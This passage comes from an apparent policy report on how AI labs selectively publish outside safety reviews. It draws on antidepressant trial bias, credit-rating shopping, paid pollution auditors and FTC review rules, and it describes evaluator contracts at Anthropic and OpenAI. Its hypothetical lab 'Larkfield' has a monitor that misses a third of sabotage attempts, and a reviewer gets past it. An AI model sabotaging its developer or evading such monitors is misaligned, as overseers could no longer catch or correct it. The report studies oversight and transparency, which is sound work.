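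### Mentioning a criticism and answering it

Labs rarely publish criticism without comment. Research on persuasion distinguishes one-sided messages, which give only the favourable case, from two-sided messages, which also include something unfavourable. A two-sided message can only mention the criticism or also answer it. Larkfield might report only that a reviewer got past its monitor, or it might also explain how it has since closed the gap.

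O'Keefe (1999) is a meta-analysis that combined about a hundred comparisons of one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention criticism of their own position. Messages that answered the criticism were on average more persuasive than one-sided ones, and messages that only mentioned it were less persuasive. Both effects were small, with correlations below 0.1. Answering the criticism also made the source more credible. Advertisements were a partial exception, because merely mentioning a drawback made them more credible but neither more nor less persuasive. O'Keefe's explanation was that people expect advertisers to hide faults, so an admission surprises them. Eisend (2006), a meta-analysis of advertising alone, also found that admitting a drawback made the source more credible.

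Readers probably regard a lab's system card as something between an advertisement and a scientific report. If they see it mostly as an advertisement, even an unanswered criticism may help the lab's credibility. However readers see it, a lab has an incentive to publish the criticisms it can answer well, even if they are not the mildest ones. A serious flaw with a good fix makes the lab look better than a small flaw that nobody knows how to fix. Selecting criticisms this way would leave out the ones readers most need, because a criticism the lab can't answer usually describes a risk that remains. OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss review included recommendations it had rejected, which at least let readers judge some of the disagreements.

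### Admitting a fault before someone else reveals it

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested this in two simulated trials. In the first, 257 students read or heard a criminal case in which a damaging fact about the defendant was absent, came from the prosecutor, or came from the defence lawyer first and then from the prosecutor. In the second, which had a similar design, 148 students heard a civil case in which a key witness could reveal the damaging fact himself. In both trials the fact did less harm when the affected side revealed it first, and the analysis suggested that revealing it made that side more credible, which reduced the harm. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found a similar gain in credibility for organisations that announced their own crises before anyone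 else did.

Comparing self-disclosure with disclosure by the prosecutor is fair only if the fact would have come out anyway. That is often true for labs, because evaluators such as METR publish on their own sites. A lab that knows a critical report is coming loses little by mentioning it first. When no one outside the lab has the report, the experiments give the lab no reason to disclose it. They also suggest that independent publication gives labs a selfish motive to be open, which matters if their other motives are weak.

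### Candour as a tactic

One objection is that if admitting faults increases trust, labs will admit them for that reason. They will choose small faults, or ones that were about to become public, and readers will reward a communications strategy as if it were honesty. The theory of chosen arguments predicts that persuaders will behave this way.

The experiments support the objection more than the researchers' advice to "come clean" might suggest. In the trust game with people who refused to answer, the researchers randomly assigned partners to be hiders or revealers. Revealing was therefore no evidence of a partner's generosity, but the first players still paid extra for it. The students in the simulated trials likewise gave a lawyer credit for disclosing something that the prosecutor was about to say. People seem to respond to the admission of a fault without asking much about why someone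 admitted it.

Audiences can become more careful if someone explains that a speaker has admitted a fault first to soften its effect. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that this tactic, called stealing thunder, stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that it had been used on them. Journalists and rival labs could give readers of system cards a similar warning, but they would need to know what the lab had left out, and often they do not.

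Some admissions in the experiments also did more harm to the source's interests than admitting a minor fault would. John's candidates admitted the worst grade available, and the vaccine messages that raised trust also reduced acceptance. Such damaging admissions are better evidence of candour, but it is unclear how far readers notice the difference. None of these experiments presented a source that admitted a small fault, gained trust from it, and then turned out to have hidden a large one. The results on discovered lies suggest that the source would lose the trust it had gained, and the small admission might even look worse in hindsight than silence, but that is a guess.

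### Trust in companies that build AI

No published experiment appears to have shown different groups none, some or all of a set of outside critiques of an AI lab and then measured their trust in the lab. Erlei and colleagues did not ask about trust in the sellers in their market experiment.

The nearest recent work on trust and AI disclosure concerns people who use AI rather than companies that make it. In thirteen experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI for a piece of work than in someone who did not mention it. This looks like the reverse of John's result, but nobody in the comparison group had refused a question, so participants had no visible omission to hold against them. Volunteering an unwelcome fact can therefore lower trust in the person, not only in the work, when silence would have gone unnoticed.

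Researchers could test the effects of selective publication directly, without much difficulty, by inventing a lab with five outside reviews, two mild and three serious. One group would learn only that the reviews took place, a second would read the two mild ones, a third would read the same two with a note that three more exist, and a fourth would read all five. Participants would rate the model's safety and the lab's candour separately, then rate both again after the second and third groups had read the missing reviews. The evidence so far suggests that the third group would trust the lab less than the fourth, and that the second would trust it more than the third until the missing reviews appeared. The first group's ranking is much harder to predict, but it would show whether publishing some reviews is worse than publishing none.

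## Selective publication in medicine and science

Outsiders can't measure how selectively AI labs publish reviews, because they have no list of the reviews that labs commissioned. For some drugs, researchers have a complete list of trials and have compared it with what journals published. They found strong publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable or striking results were more likely to be published than other studies.

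Readers often cannot detect selective publication from the published studies alone. A common test is the funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its size. Chance affects small studies more, so their results should spread out evenly on both sides of the average, giving the chart a funnel shape. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side has fewer points. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew funnel plots for the published trials of 12 antidepressants and found no sign of this imbalance, although almost a third of the trials were missing.

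### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The missing trials came to light through the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and must say in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results obtained by those methods and hand over the raw data for every registered trial, including any that went badly.

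*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with journal articles. Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues looked for an article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which included 12,564 patients in total. When they found none, they asked the drug company. The table compares the FDA's verdict on each trial with whether and how the trial was published. "Questionable" trials were neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several others.

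| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94 percent) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged 51 percent of the full set of trials positive. The 48 apparent successes included 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive.

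Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 percent higher. For the published trials alone, the average in the FDA's data was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 came from how the articles reported the published trials.

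The inflation varied from 11 to 69 percent between drugs, so no single discount could correct for it. In the FDA's data, fluoxetine (Prozac) and sertraline (Zoloft) had the same effect size, 0.26. In the journals, fluoxetine had 0.29 and sertraline 0.42. All the fluoxetine trials had been published, but 60 percent of the sertraline trials had not. A doctor who marked down every published result by the same amount would still have preferred sertraline. Readers who compare AI labs using one discount for all of them could likewise favour the lab that hides the most.

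The missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, which may be why the funnel plots looked normal. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down. They also stress that all 12 drugs beat the placebo when they combined each drug's trials, so the journal articles exaggerated a real benefit.

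### What changed for newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials of these drugs, 15 were positive, and all 15 were published in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results stated openly, six were never published, and two were published in a form that made them look successful.

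Journals had therefore openly reported 47 percent of the unsuccessful trials, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though these were also the doses that had done best in trials.

There were only four drugs, and the improvement was uneven. Vilazodone accounted for five of the eight hidden or disguised trials and desvenlafaxine for the other three. The two newest drugs had none. Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials played a major part, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of the improvement anyway.

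### Three ways to lose a bad result

The antidepressant studies include measured examples of three mechanisms, each of which has a counterpart in how an AI lab can handle outside reviews.

The simplest form of selective publication is leaving a result unpublished. Of the 36 older trials that the FDA did not judge positive, 22 were never published, compared with one of the 38 positive ones. Larkfield similarly left two of its four reviews unpublished. Unlike a drug company, a lab with its own website can't blame journals for rejecting a dull paper.

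Outcome switching is harder to spot. A trial usually measures many outcomes, and its plan names one as the primary outcome, which is used to judge whether the drug worked. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing positive by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Researchers who choose their primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a success. Turner and colleagues found 11 articles on the older drugs that presented a different, positive result as if it were the primary one. Nine omitted the real primary result, and two gave it less prominence than the positive one.

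Suppose Larkfield hires a reviewer to measure how many sabotage attempts its monitor misses. The reviewer finds that the monitor misses a third of them but seldom raises a false alarm. Larkfield publishes the section on false alarms as the main finding and cuts the rest. Readers could catch this only if they knew what the reviewer was hired to measure.

Favourable wording leaves the bad result in the text but draws attention away from it. Two trials of desvenlafaxine had each failed on the primary outcome. A single article combined them and reported a positive result in its abstract and at the start of its results section, but did not report the separate failures until the fifth page of the results. The article also changed how it handled patients who dropped out, which made the combined result significant. The 2022 update calculated that combining the two trials by the planned method would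 have given an effect size of only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

A lab has the same opportunity when it writes its own summary of reviews in a system card. If two reviewers each found a serious weakness, Larkfield could report one reassuring average across both reviews and mention the weaknesses only in an appendix.

### What trial registration reveals

Medicine's main remedy for selective publication is registration, in which researchers enter a trial in a public database before it starts. An entry in the US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, must give the trial's purpose, design, locations, eligibility rules, and primary and secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*).

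Trial registration lets readers see that a trial exists, so they can notice if its results never appear. They can also see which result was planned as the main one and notice if it was switched. By counting the entries, they can learn the size of the pool from which the published results were chosen. Pool size made a large difference in the earlier calculation about three favourable reviews. Registration does much less against favourable wording, since the entry doesn't specify how an article should describe its findings.

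Voluntary registration did not achieve much. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals said they would publish only trials registered in advance, and over five months in 2005 the rate of registration rose by 73 percent. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a database of results.

Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues reported in their 2022 update that uncollected fines under that law came to more than $5 billion, and that many journals which officially required registration still published trials that had registered late or not at all. The FDA gets better compliance for its own files because a company can't sell a drug without its approval. People who are supposed to fill in a public list face no such barrier if they don't. A list of outside reviews of AI labs would have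 the same problem, as a later section discusses.

Some journals go further and use Registered Reports. Before anyone has collected data, they review a study's plan and provisionally decide whether to publish the study. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, though few of the major medical ones did. Before a reviewer starts work, a lab could similarly sign a contract to publish the review.

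### Fewer successes after registration

If registration stops researchers from picking their best result, fewer trials should find a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

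Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Outcome switching is a better explanation for the difference in success rates than non-publication, which is unlikely because the institute had found that 97 percent of its trials of this size were published. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent), depending on how many of these 12 were also among the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That range is close to the success rate of the earlier trials.

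Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't prove registration caused the fall. Every trial switched at the same date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. They ruled out some alternatives, including a shift towards testing drugs against other treatments, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Improvements in ordinary care for heart patients, which make it harder for a new treatment to add anything, could still explain the fall, as could the institute's greater involvement in running the trials.

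Two successes in 25 is also low for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* analysed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The comparison is rough because some of those trials aimed only to show that a treatment was no worse than another, but it suggests that chance or the choice of drugs made the later heart trials look especially bad.

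A lab that adopted a similar rule should expect its published reviews to become less flattering even if its models were no more dangerous than before. Readers unaware of the rule might conclude that safety had got worse and prefer a competitor that still chose which results to headline after seeing them.

### Trust after failed replications

The public could learn from replication studies that published findings in psychology are less reliable than they looked. In 2015, a large project repeated 100 published psychology experiments and got the original result in only about a third to a half of them, depending on the measure. The problem extends beyond psychology. The blog Replication Index reports that a broader 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues could replicate only about 50 percent of claims that were originally significant.

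*No Replication, No Trust?* (Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, 2020) used five online studies, each with about 270 to 300 people, to test how such news affects trust. In the first, participants guessed on average that 61 of the 100 experiments had replicated, and those who guessed higher also trusted psychologists more. In the other four, the researchers told participants a number and sometimes added an explanation or news of reforms. Participants then rated statements such as "I trust the psychological science community to do what is right" from 1 to 7.

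| Study | What participants read | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 of 100 experiments replicated | 4.63 |
| 2 | 61 replicated | 4.94 |
| 2 | 83 replicated | 5.26 |
| 3 | 39 replicated | 4.66 |
| 3 | 39 replicated, but research has since become more open | 4.80 |
| 3 | 83 replicated | 5.27 |
| 4 | 39 replicated | 4.76 |
| 4 | 39 replicated, because human behaviour varies with hidden factors | 4.80 |
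| 4 | 39 replicated, because of questionable research practices | 4.45 |
| 5 | 39 replicated | 4.35 |
| 5 | 39 replicated; after reforms, still only 41 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 39 replicated; after reforms, 83 | 4.54 |

Low replication reduced trust by about half a standard deviation in both studies that compared it with high replication. None of the attempts to repair trust raised it by more than chance could explain, including telling people that reforms had worked. Most groups had fewer than 100 people, so the studies could easily have missed a small benefit.

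The fourth study is the most directly relevant to selective publication. Its text on questionable practices told participants that researchers often publish only spectacular results. People who read this trusted psychologists less than people who read about hidden factors. Their average trust was also lower than that of people who got no explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. Learning that the problem came from selection may therefore reduce trust somewhat more than learning only that the results were unreliable, though the evidence is weak.

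Wingen and colleagues considered whether psychologists should keep quiet about failed replications and rejected the idea as unethical. They also warned that a failed cover-up might damage trust even more, but they did not test this.

Other experiments on how reforms affect trust have had mixed results. In one with 1,129 people (Anvari and Lakens, 2018, as described by Wingen), those who heard about both the crisis and the reforms trusted future research less than those who heard only about the crisis. But in a 2021 study by Altenmüller and others, individual researchers who committed themselves to reforms gained trust. A lab is perhaps more like an individual researcher than a whole science, since people can easily tell who is responsible for its promises.

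A longer explanation may also help. *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science* showed 390 people in Germany one of two videos. One spent seven and a half minutes on the crisis and its causes, and the other added three and a half minutes on reforms. People who saw the longer video trusted researchers slightly more (5.2 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale) and current findings more (5.3 against 5.0), but they trusted findings from before the crisis much less (3.7 against 4.4).

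That seems a reasonable response to the facts. A lab that convincingly explained how it had changed its publication policy might likewise make readers doubt its older system cards. But everyone in the experiment learned about the crisis, so it can't show whether admitting a problem and fixing it leaves people more trusting than if they had never heard of it.

### When selection can serve readers

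In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, the economists Frankel and Kasy (2022) defend a form of selective publication. They argue that readers have limited attention, and a study that leaves their decisions unchanged uses it up without benefiting them. To help its readers, a journal should therefore publish the results that would change their beliefs the most.

Suppose readers think that Larkfield's monitor catches about 80 percent of sabotage attempts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A new review measures the rate with a standard error of 5 points. In the standard version of the model, the rule is to publish if

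|X − μ| ≥ (1 + S²/σ²) × √c,

where X is the review's result, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of readers' prior belief, S is the standard error and c is the cost of their attention. If the review is worth reading only when it moves readers' estimate by at least 4 points, then √c is 4 and the cutoff is 1.25 × 4 = 5 points. The review should appear if it puts the rate at 75 percent or below, or at 85 percent or above. A rougher review with a standard error of 10 would have to differ from 80 by 8 points, because readers should give it less weight.

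This rule treats good and bad surprises alike, whereas a lab protecting its image would favour good ones. When readers face a yes-or-no decision, the rule can even favour criticism. If people will use Larkfield's model unless they learn of a serious problem, only a review bad enough to stop them is worth their time, because a favourable one wouldn't change their decision.

Selection can mislead readers even when the publisher means well. Suppose the monitor's true rate is 84 percent. The results published under the rule for the more precise review will average about 87 percent, because most results close to 80 percent are not published. Readers who combine the published figure with a sound prior belief can allow for this, but those who take it at face value will, on average, overestimate the rate. Frankel and Kasy prove that standard statistical methods remain valid only if publication does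 not depend on the result at all. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy, 2021) discusses dividing the work between different kinds of journal, including some for null results and replications.

Unsurprising results can also be worth publishing if more evidence is coming. In a two-period version of the model, a precise but unsurprising result in the first period stops readers from overreacting to a noisy one in the second. For example, a solid review confirming that Larkfield's monitor works about as well as expected would be useful if an alarming anecdote spread on social media a month later.

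Frankel and Kasy's argument assumes that the publisher wants what readers want, and it leaves out the private incentives of researchers and journals. An independent evaluator choosing which of its findings to put on the first page might come close to meeting this assumption, but a lab choosing among reviews of its own product does not. Frankel also said, in an article by the American Economic Association, that if someone has to decide where readers direct their attention, "there actually is a benefit of highlighting the surprising studies," but that it would be better still if researchers published all their data. Website space isn't scarce, so a lab could put the most surprising findings in its system card and every full review in an archive, except for passages that would be dangerous to publish.

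In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) model researchers who choose their methods and may manipulate their results. They find that eliminating manipulation completely can be a mistake. If the only trustworthy studies are very expensive, researchers will do them only if they have a high chance of publication, so the journal has to publish many results that hardly matter. It may do better to accept cheaper studies and tolerate some bias. Similarly, if outside reviews remain voluntary, requiring each one to be long, intrusive and fully public could leave readers with fewer reviews. The comparison is loose because publication rewards the researchers in this model but is closer to a penalty for a lab that receives a critical review.

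## Evidence from film reviews, credit ratings and paid auditors

Film studios, companies that borrow money and polluting factories have all had some control over which outsiders judge them, as AI labs do. Researchers have estimated what studios and borrowers gain from this control, and have tested what happens when factories lose it.

### Films withheld from critics

Studios usually show a film to critics before release so that reviews can appear by opening day. Sometimes they don't, which the industry calls a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings were associated with 10 to 30 percent more revenue at the US box office. Unraveling theory predicts no such gain, because audiences should assume a film hidden from critics is bad.

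The researchers compared films released between 2000 and 2009 that had similar ratings, budgets, advertising, stars, genres and numbers of cinemas. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), a companion paper, reports estimates that imply a cold opening went with about 23 percent more revenue on the opening weekend and 34 percent more in total.

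These figures don't prove that hiding a film from critics caused the extra revenue. Studios withheld only weak films, with an average critics' score of 30 out of 100 and none above 67, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if they withheld a good one. An unmeasured advantage, such as an unusually good trailer, could also explain the extra revenue. Brown and colleagues checked marketing budgets, since a studio with such a trailer should spend more to show it. But among cold-opened films, those with unusually heavy marketing had lower revenue.

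The premium also came mostly from films released from 2006 to 2009, when studios opened about 18 percent of films without showing them to critics first, compared with 6 percent in the years before. The estimated premium for those earlier years was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Brown and colleagues think audiences under-reacted because many people did not ask why there were no reviews. In the model that best fits the later years, audiences expected a film withheld from critics to be better than half of all films, but the average withheld film was better than only about a quarter. Trusting receivers in the laboratory experiments made the same mistake about silent senders. IMDb users also rated films withheld from critics about half a point lower out of ten than comparable films, which suggests they had expected something better.

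Anyone who looked for a review on opening day could have noticed that there was none, but the advertising didn't mention it. Brown and colleagues suggest that audiences were slow to learn because new moviegoers keep arriving, with people aged 12 to 24 buying a third of cinema tickets. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Studios seem to have learned faster, since they withheld more films from critics as the decade went on.

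Reviews of these films usually appeared by the Monday after release, so later earnings can help show whether the effect lasted. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, compared films with the same opening-weekend earnings. After that weekend, the cold-opened films earned 3 to 10 percent less than the others, depending on the method, though the evidence for any difference was weak. The draft found no premium in Britain, Mexico or the US rental market, where films usually arrived after the American reviews. The 2013 paper describes the premium abroad more cautiously, as "less pronounced."

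Audiences therefore seem to have stopped overestimating these films once reviews came out, but the studios kept the money from the first weekend. Total revenue also stayed higher, perhaps because a strong opening attracted more people. There is no sign that withholding films hurt the studios, and Brown and colleagues conclude that studios could have profited by doing it more often.

For AI labs, this evidence is about publishing no outside criticism rather than publishing only some of it. It suggests that withholding all of it can be profitable when the product is bad and people decide quickly. A new AI model gets much of its publicity in the first few days, as a film does. But a cinema ticket is a small, one-off purchase, and few people choose films by studio. A lab needs the same customers and regulators to believe it next year, so a disappointing product could harm it more than a bad film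 harms a studio.

Studios can also be selective about who comments first. According to TheWrap's *Who Needs Critics When You Have Influencers?*, Lionsgate let people share "social reactions" to its film *Borderlands* two days before critics could publish reviews. The film still earned only $33 million worldwide on a $110 million budget. The timing of reviews can also indicate a film's quality. Follows, in *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?*, analysed 175,902 reviews and found that those published months before release averaged in the low 70s, while those from the last few days before release averaged in the low 60s. Much of this gap probably reflects film festivals, which tend to show better films and show them early.

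### Shopping for a credit rating

When a company borrows by selling bonds, it usually pays a credit rating agency, such as Moody's, to grade how likely it is to repay. In rating shopping, the company gets preliminary ratings from several agencies and publishes only the most favourable. The published rating is genuine, but investors can't see the ones the company turned down. Larkfield makes the same kind of selection when it commissions four reviews and publishes two.

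Skreta and Veldkamp asked in 2009 why ratings had become inflated only recently, although companies had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argued that it happened because financial products had become more complex. Agencies give nearly the same rating to a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by shopping around. They disagree more about a complex product, so the highest rating is much too high, even if every agency is honest and right on average.

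Suppose that three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of their three ratings will be 0.08 grades too high on average if the errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of a grade, and 0.85 grades too high if the standard deviation is a whole grade. Reviewers of AI models probably disagree more about whether a model might sabotage its developer than about how often it answers chemistry questions correctly. If so, labs would gain most from shopping for favorable reviews on the questions where readers most need outside help.

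In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, investors take ratings at face value. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, showed that selective disclosure can persist even when investors are fully rational. In their model, a company can buy a rating from one agency and then secretly buy one from another, so an investor who sees one good rating doesn't know whether the company is withholding a bad one.

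Suppose that 40 percent of projects are good and that each agency's verdict, high or low, is right 80 percent of the time. One high rating raises the chance that a project is good to 73 percent, and a low rating from the other agency would bring it back to 40 percent. Half of the companies with a high rating buy another and hide it if it is low. Out of every 100 companies with a high first rating, 50 stop there, 32 get another high rating and publish both, and 18 get a low one and hide it. An investor who sees a single high rating should therefore estimate the chance that the project is good as

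(50 × 0.73 + 18 × 0.40) / 68 = 0.64.

The 50 companies that hid nothing get 64 percent when they deserve 73, because they look the same as the 18 that hid ratings. Those 18 can sell their projects for more than the projects are worth. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, such companies go ahead with projects that lose money on average, so selection does harm even though investors are right on average. Being able to hide ratings also leaves companies as a group worse off, because they pay for ratings that nobody needs.

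If investors can see every request for a rating, unraveling leads companies to publish every rating they buy, so they have no reason to shop for a better one. A disclosure rule only has to reveal that a company bought a rating, not what the rating was. A public register of AI labs' outside reviews would work the same way. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring companies to disclose preliminary ratings, but it never adopted the rule.

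Some US investors seem to allow for ratings shopping. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019), Kronlund found that companies tended to get their new bonds rated by agencies that were generous to them, especially when a bond had only one rating. Less favourable ratings often appeared only after the company had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors demanded higher interest on them. Most readers of an AI system card don't have money at stake as professional investors do, and they can't demand a higher return when they doubt what they read.

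### What happened when India revealed rejected ratings

India tried a stronger rule than the one Sangiorgi and Spatt recommend. From January 2017, rating agencies had to publish the ratings that companies rejected as well as the ones they accepted. *What Happens When Ratings Shopping is Visible?* (Kallapur, Khizer and colleagues, 2022) compares 57,478 ratings of 12,094 firms from the three years before the rule and the three years after.

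Kallapur and colleagues could not observe rejected ratings before 2017, so they measured shopping roughly, by the share of debts rated by only one agency. This share fell from 85 to 81 percent, so companies may have hidden fewer bad ratings. But the share of debts rated by India's three smaller agencies rose from 17 to 27 percent, and the researchers think companies were choosing agencies they expected to be lenient. A company can find out informally what rating an agency is likely to give, and if it never asks for the rating, it has none to disclose.

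Ratings rose by about 6 percent on a 19-point scale, and firms rated as safe investments defaulted within a year more often. Both increases were larger at the smaller agencies. The rule therefore seems to have failed in its main aim, perhaps because it made a strict agency riskier to approach.

This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence because every agency came under the rule at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and the same order changed several other requirements. About 95 percent of the ratings were for bank loans and similar facilities, and banks may welcome inflated ratings because these can reduce the capital they must hold. Ratings and missed defaults rose less for other debt.

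The comparison with AI labs is fairly close, since labs also choose which reviewers to approach. Even if a register recorded every review a lab commissioned, the lab could avoid strict reviewers and publish everything the lenient ones wrote. Readers would need to know who the reviewers were and how harsh they had been with other labs. They could probably find this out, because AI has only a handful of experienced evaluators, and they might notice if a lab stopped using a well-known one.

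### Auditors that factories choose and pay

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 factories to a different system and left 240 under the old one.

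The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so factories could not reward or punish them.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

The audits under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), but the figure was 59 percent in the back-checks. Implausibly many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

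Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that had not chosen them. Incentives therefore seem to explain the difference better than the honesty of particular auditors does. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because all three began together.

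Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. The effect was modest, but the researchers had changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits. Honest reports made the regulator more likely to catch the worst offenders, which gave those factories more reason to clean up.

None of the factories had to suppress a report, because the measurements were already biased. Publishing every audit in full would only have spread the false figures. A reader of a single Gujarat audit would not have noticed anything missing, since the suspicious pattern appeared only across many audits, and factories faced few consequences for false reports until the system changed. Larkfield could likewise publish every outside review in full and still mislead readers if its reviewers depended on it for their next contract.

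AI reviews differ from these audits in two important ways. First, someone else can check soon afterwards whether a chimney reading was right, but no one can check a judgement about catastrophic risk that way. Back-checks would work better for narrower findings, such as the share of attacks that a monitor misses. Second, AI evaluators may care more about their reputations, and some accept no payment from the lab. The experiment shows how badly a market for paid reviews can fail, but it doesn't measure how often AI reviews are false.

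### Hiding bad customer reviews as deception

In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first case over hiding negative customer reviews. It alleged that Fashion Nova, an online clothing shop, had set its software to publish four- and five-star reviews automatically and hold the rest for approval. From late 2015 to November 2019, according to the FTC, the company approved none of the hundreds of thousands of reviews it held. Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle the case.

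Every review that Fashion Nova published could have been genuine. The FTC argued that by displaying them as its customer reviews, the company implied that they reflected the views of everyone who had submitted one. Shoppers couldn't tell that any were missing, because a page of four- and five-star reviews looks the same whether the shop has hidden the bad ones or never received any. The settlement required Fashion Nova to publish all reviews of the products it was still selling, with exceptions such as obscene, unlawful or irrelevant ones.

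An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 turned this reasoning into a general ban. A business may not suggest that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received if it is withholding some because they are negative. It may still withhold reviews for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, as long as it applies the same criteria to favourable and unfavourable ones. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can face civil penalties for each violation.

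This is close to the distinction between partial and selective publication. Under such a rule, a lab could delete trade secrets from a critical outside review only if it would also delete them from a flattering one. But the rule covers customer reviews, not expert assessments that a company commissions. The FTC might still be able to use its general powers against deception if a lab presented three favourable reviews as the complete results of its outside testing, though it would be much harder to accuse a lab that called them "selected reviews".

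Enforcement would also be harder against AI labs. Fashion Nova's customers could notice that their own reviews had not appeared, and investigators could count the held reviews, which were still in the company's system. An outside reviewer who knows what a lab left out may be barred by a confidentiality agreement from telling anyone.

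## Who decides what is published from outside reviews of AI labs

In most outside reviews, a contract between the lab and the reviewer determines how much the public will see. These contracts are seldom public, but by late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and METR had described some of their main terms. A few laws also require some disclosure, and researchers have proposed stricter rules for several of the stages at which labs can be selective.

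### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access close to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto these reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

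METR had published its own approach to such restrictions the day before. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR may tell readers whether the lab has redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depend significantly on the missing information. METR used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

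METR's right to say that its findings don't depend on redacted passages is more useful to readers than its right to say that redactions exist. Most reports on a lab's internal systems will probably contain some redactions, so readers learn little from knowing that they exist. But METR has good reason to say that its findings don't depend on the missing passages whenever this is true, so readers of a redacted METR report without such a statement should suspect that something important is missing. They still won't know whether the missing part was good or bad for the lab.

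Anthropic told Reuters that it reviews and approves reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work, but that established evaluators decide their own methods, their findings and what to publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Some checking is reasonable, because a newcomer might well misread a test result. But Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without having the power to approve it.

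OpenAI told Reuters that it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. In November it described similar terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

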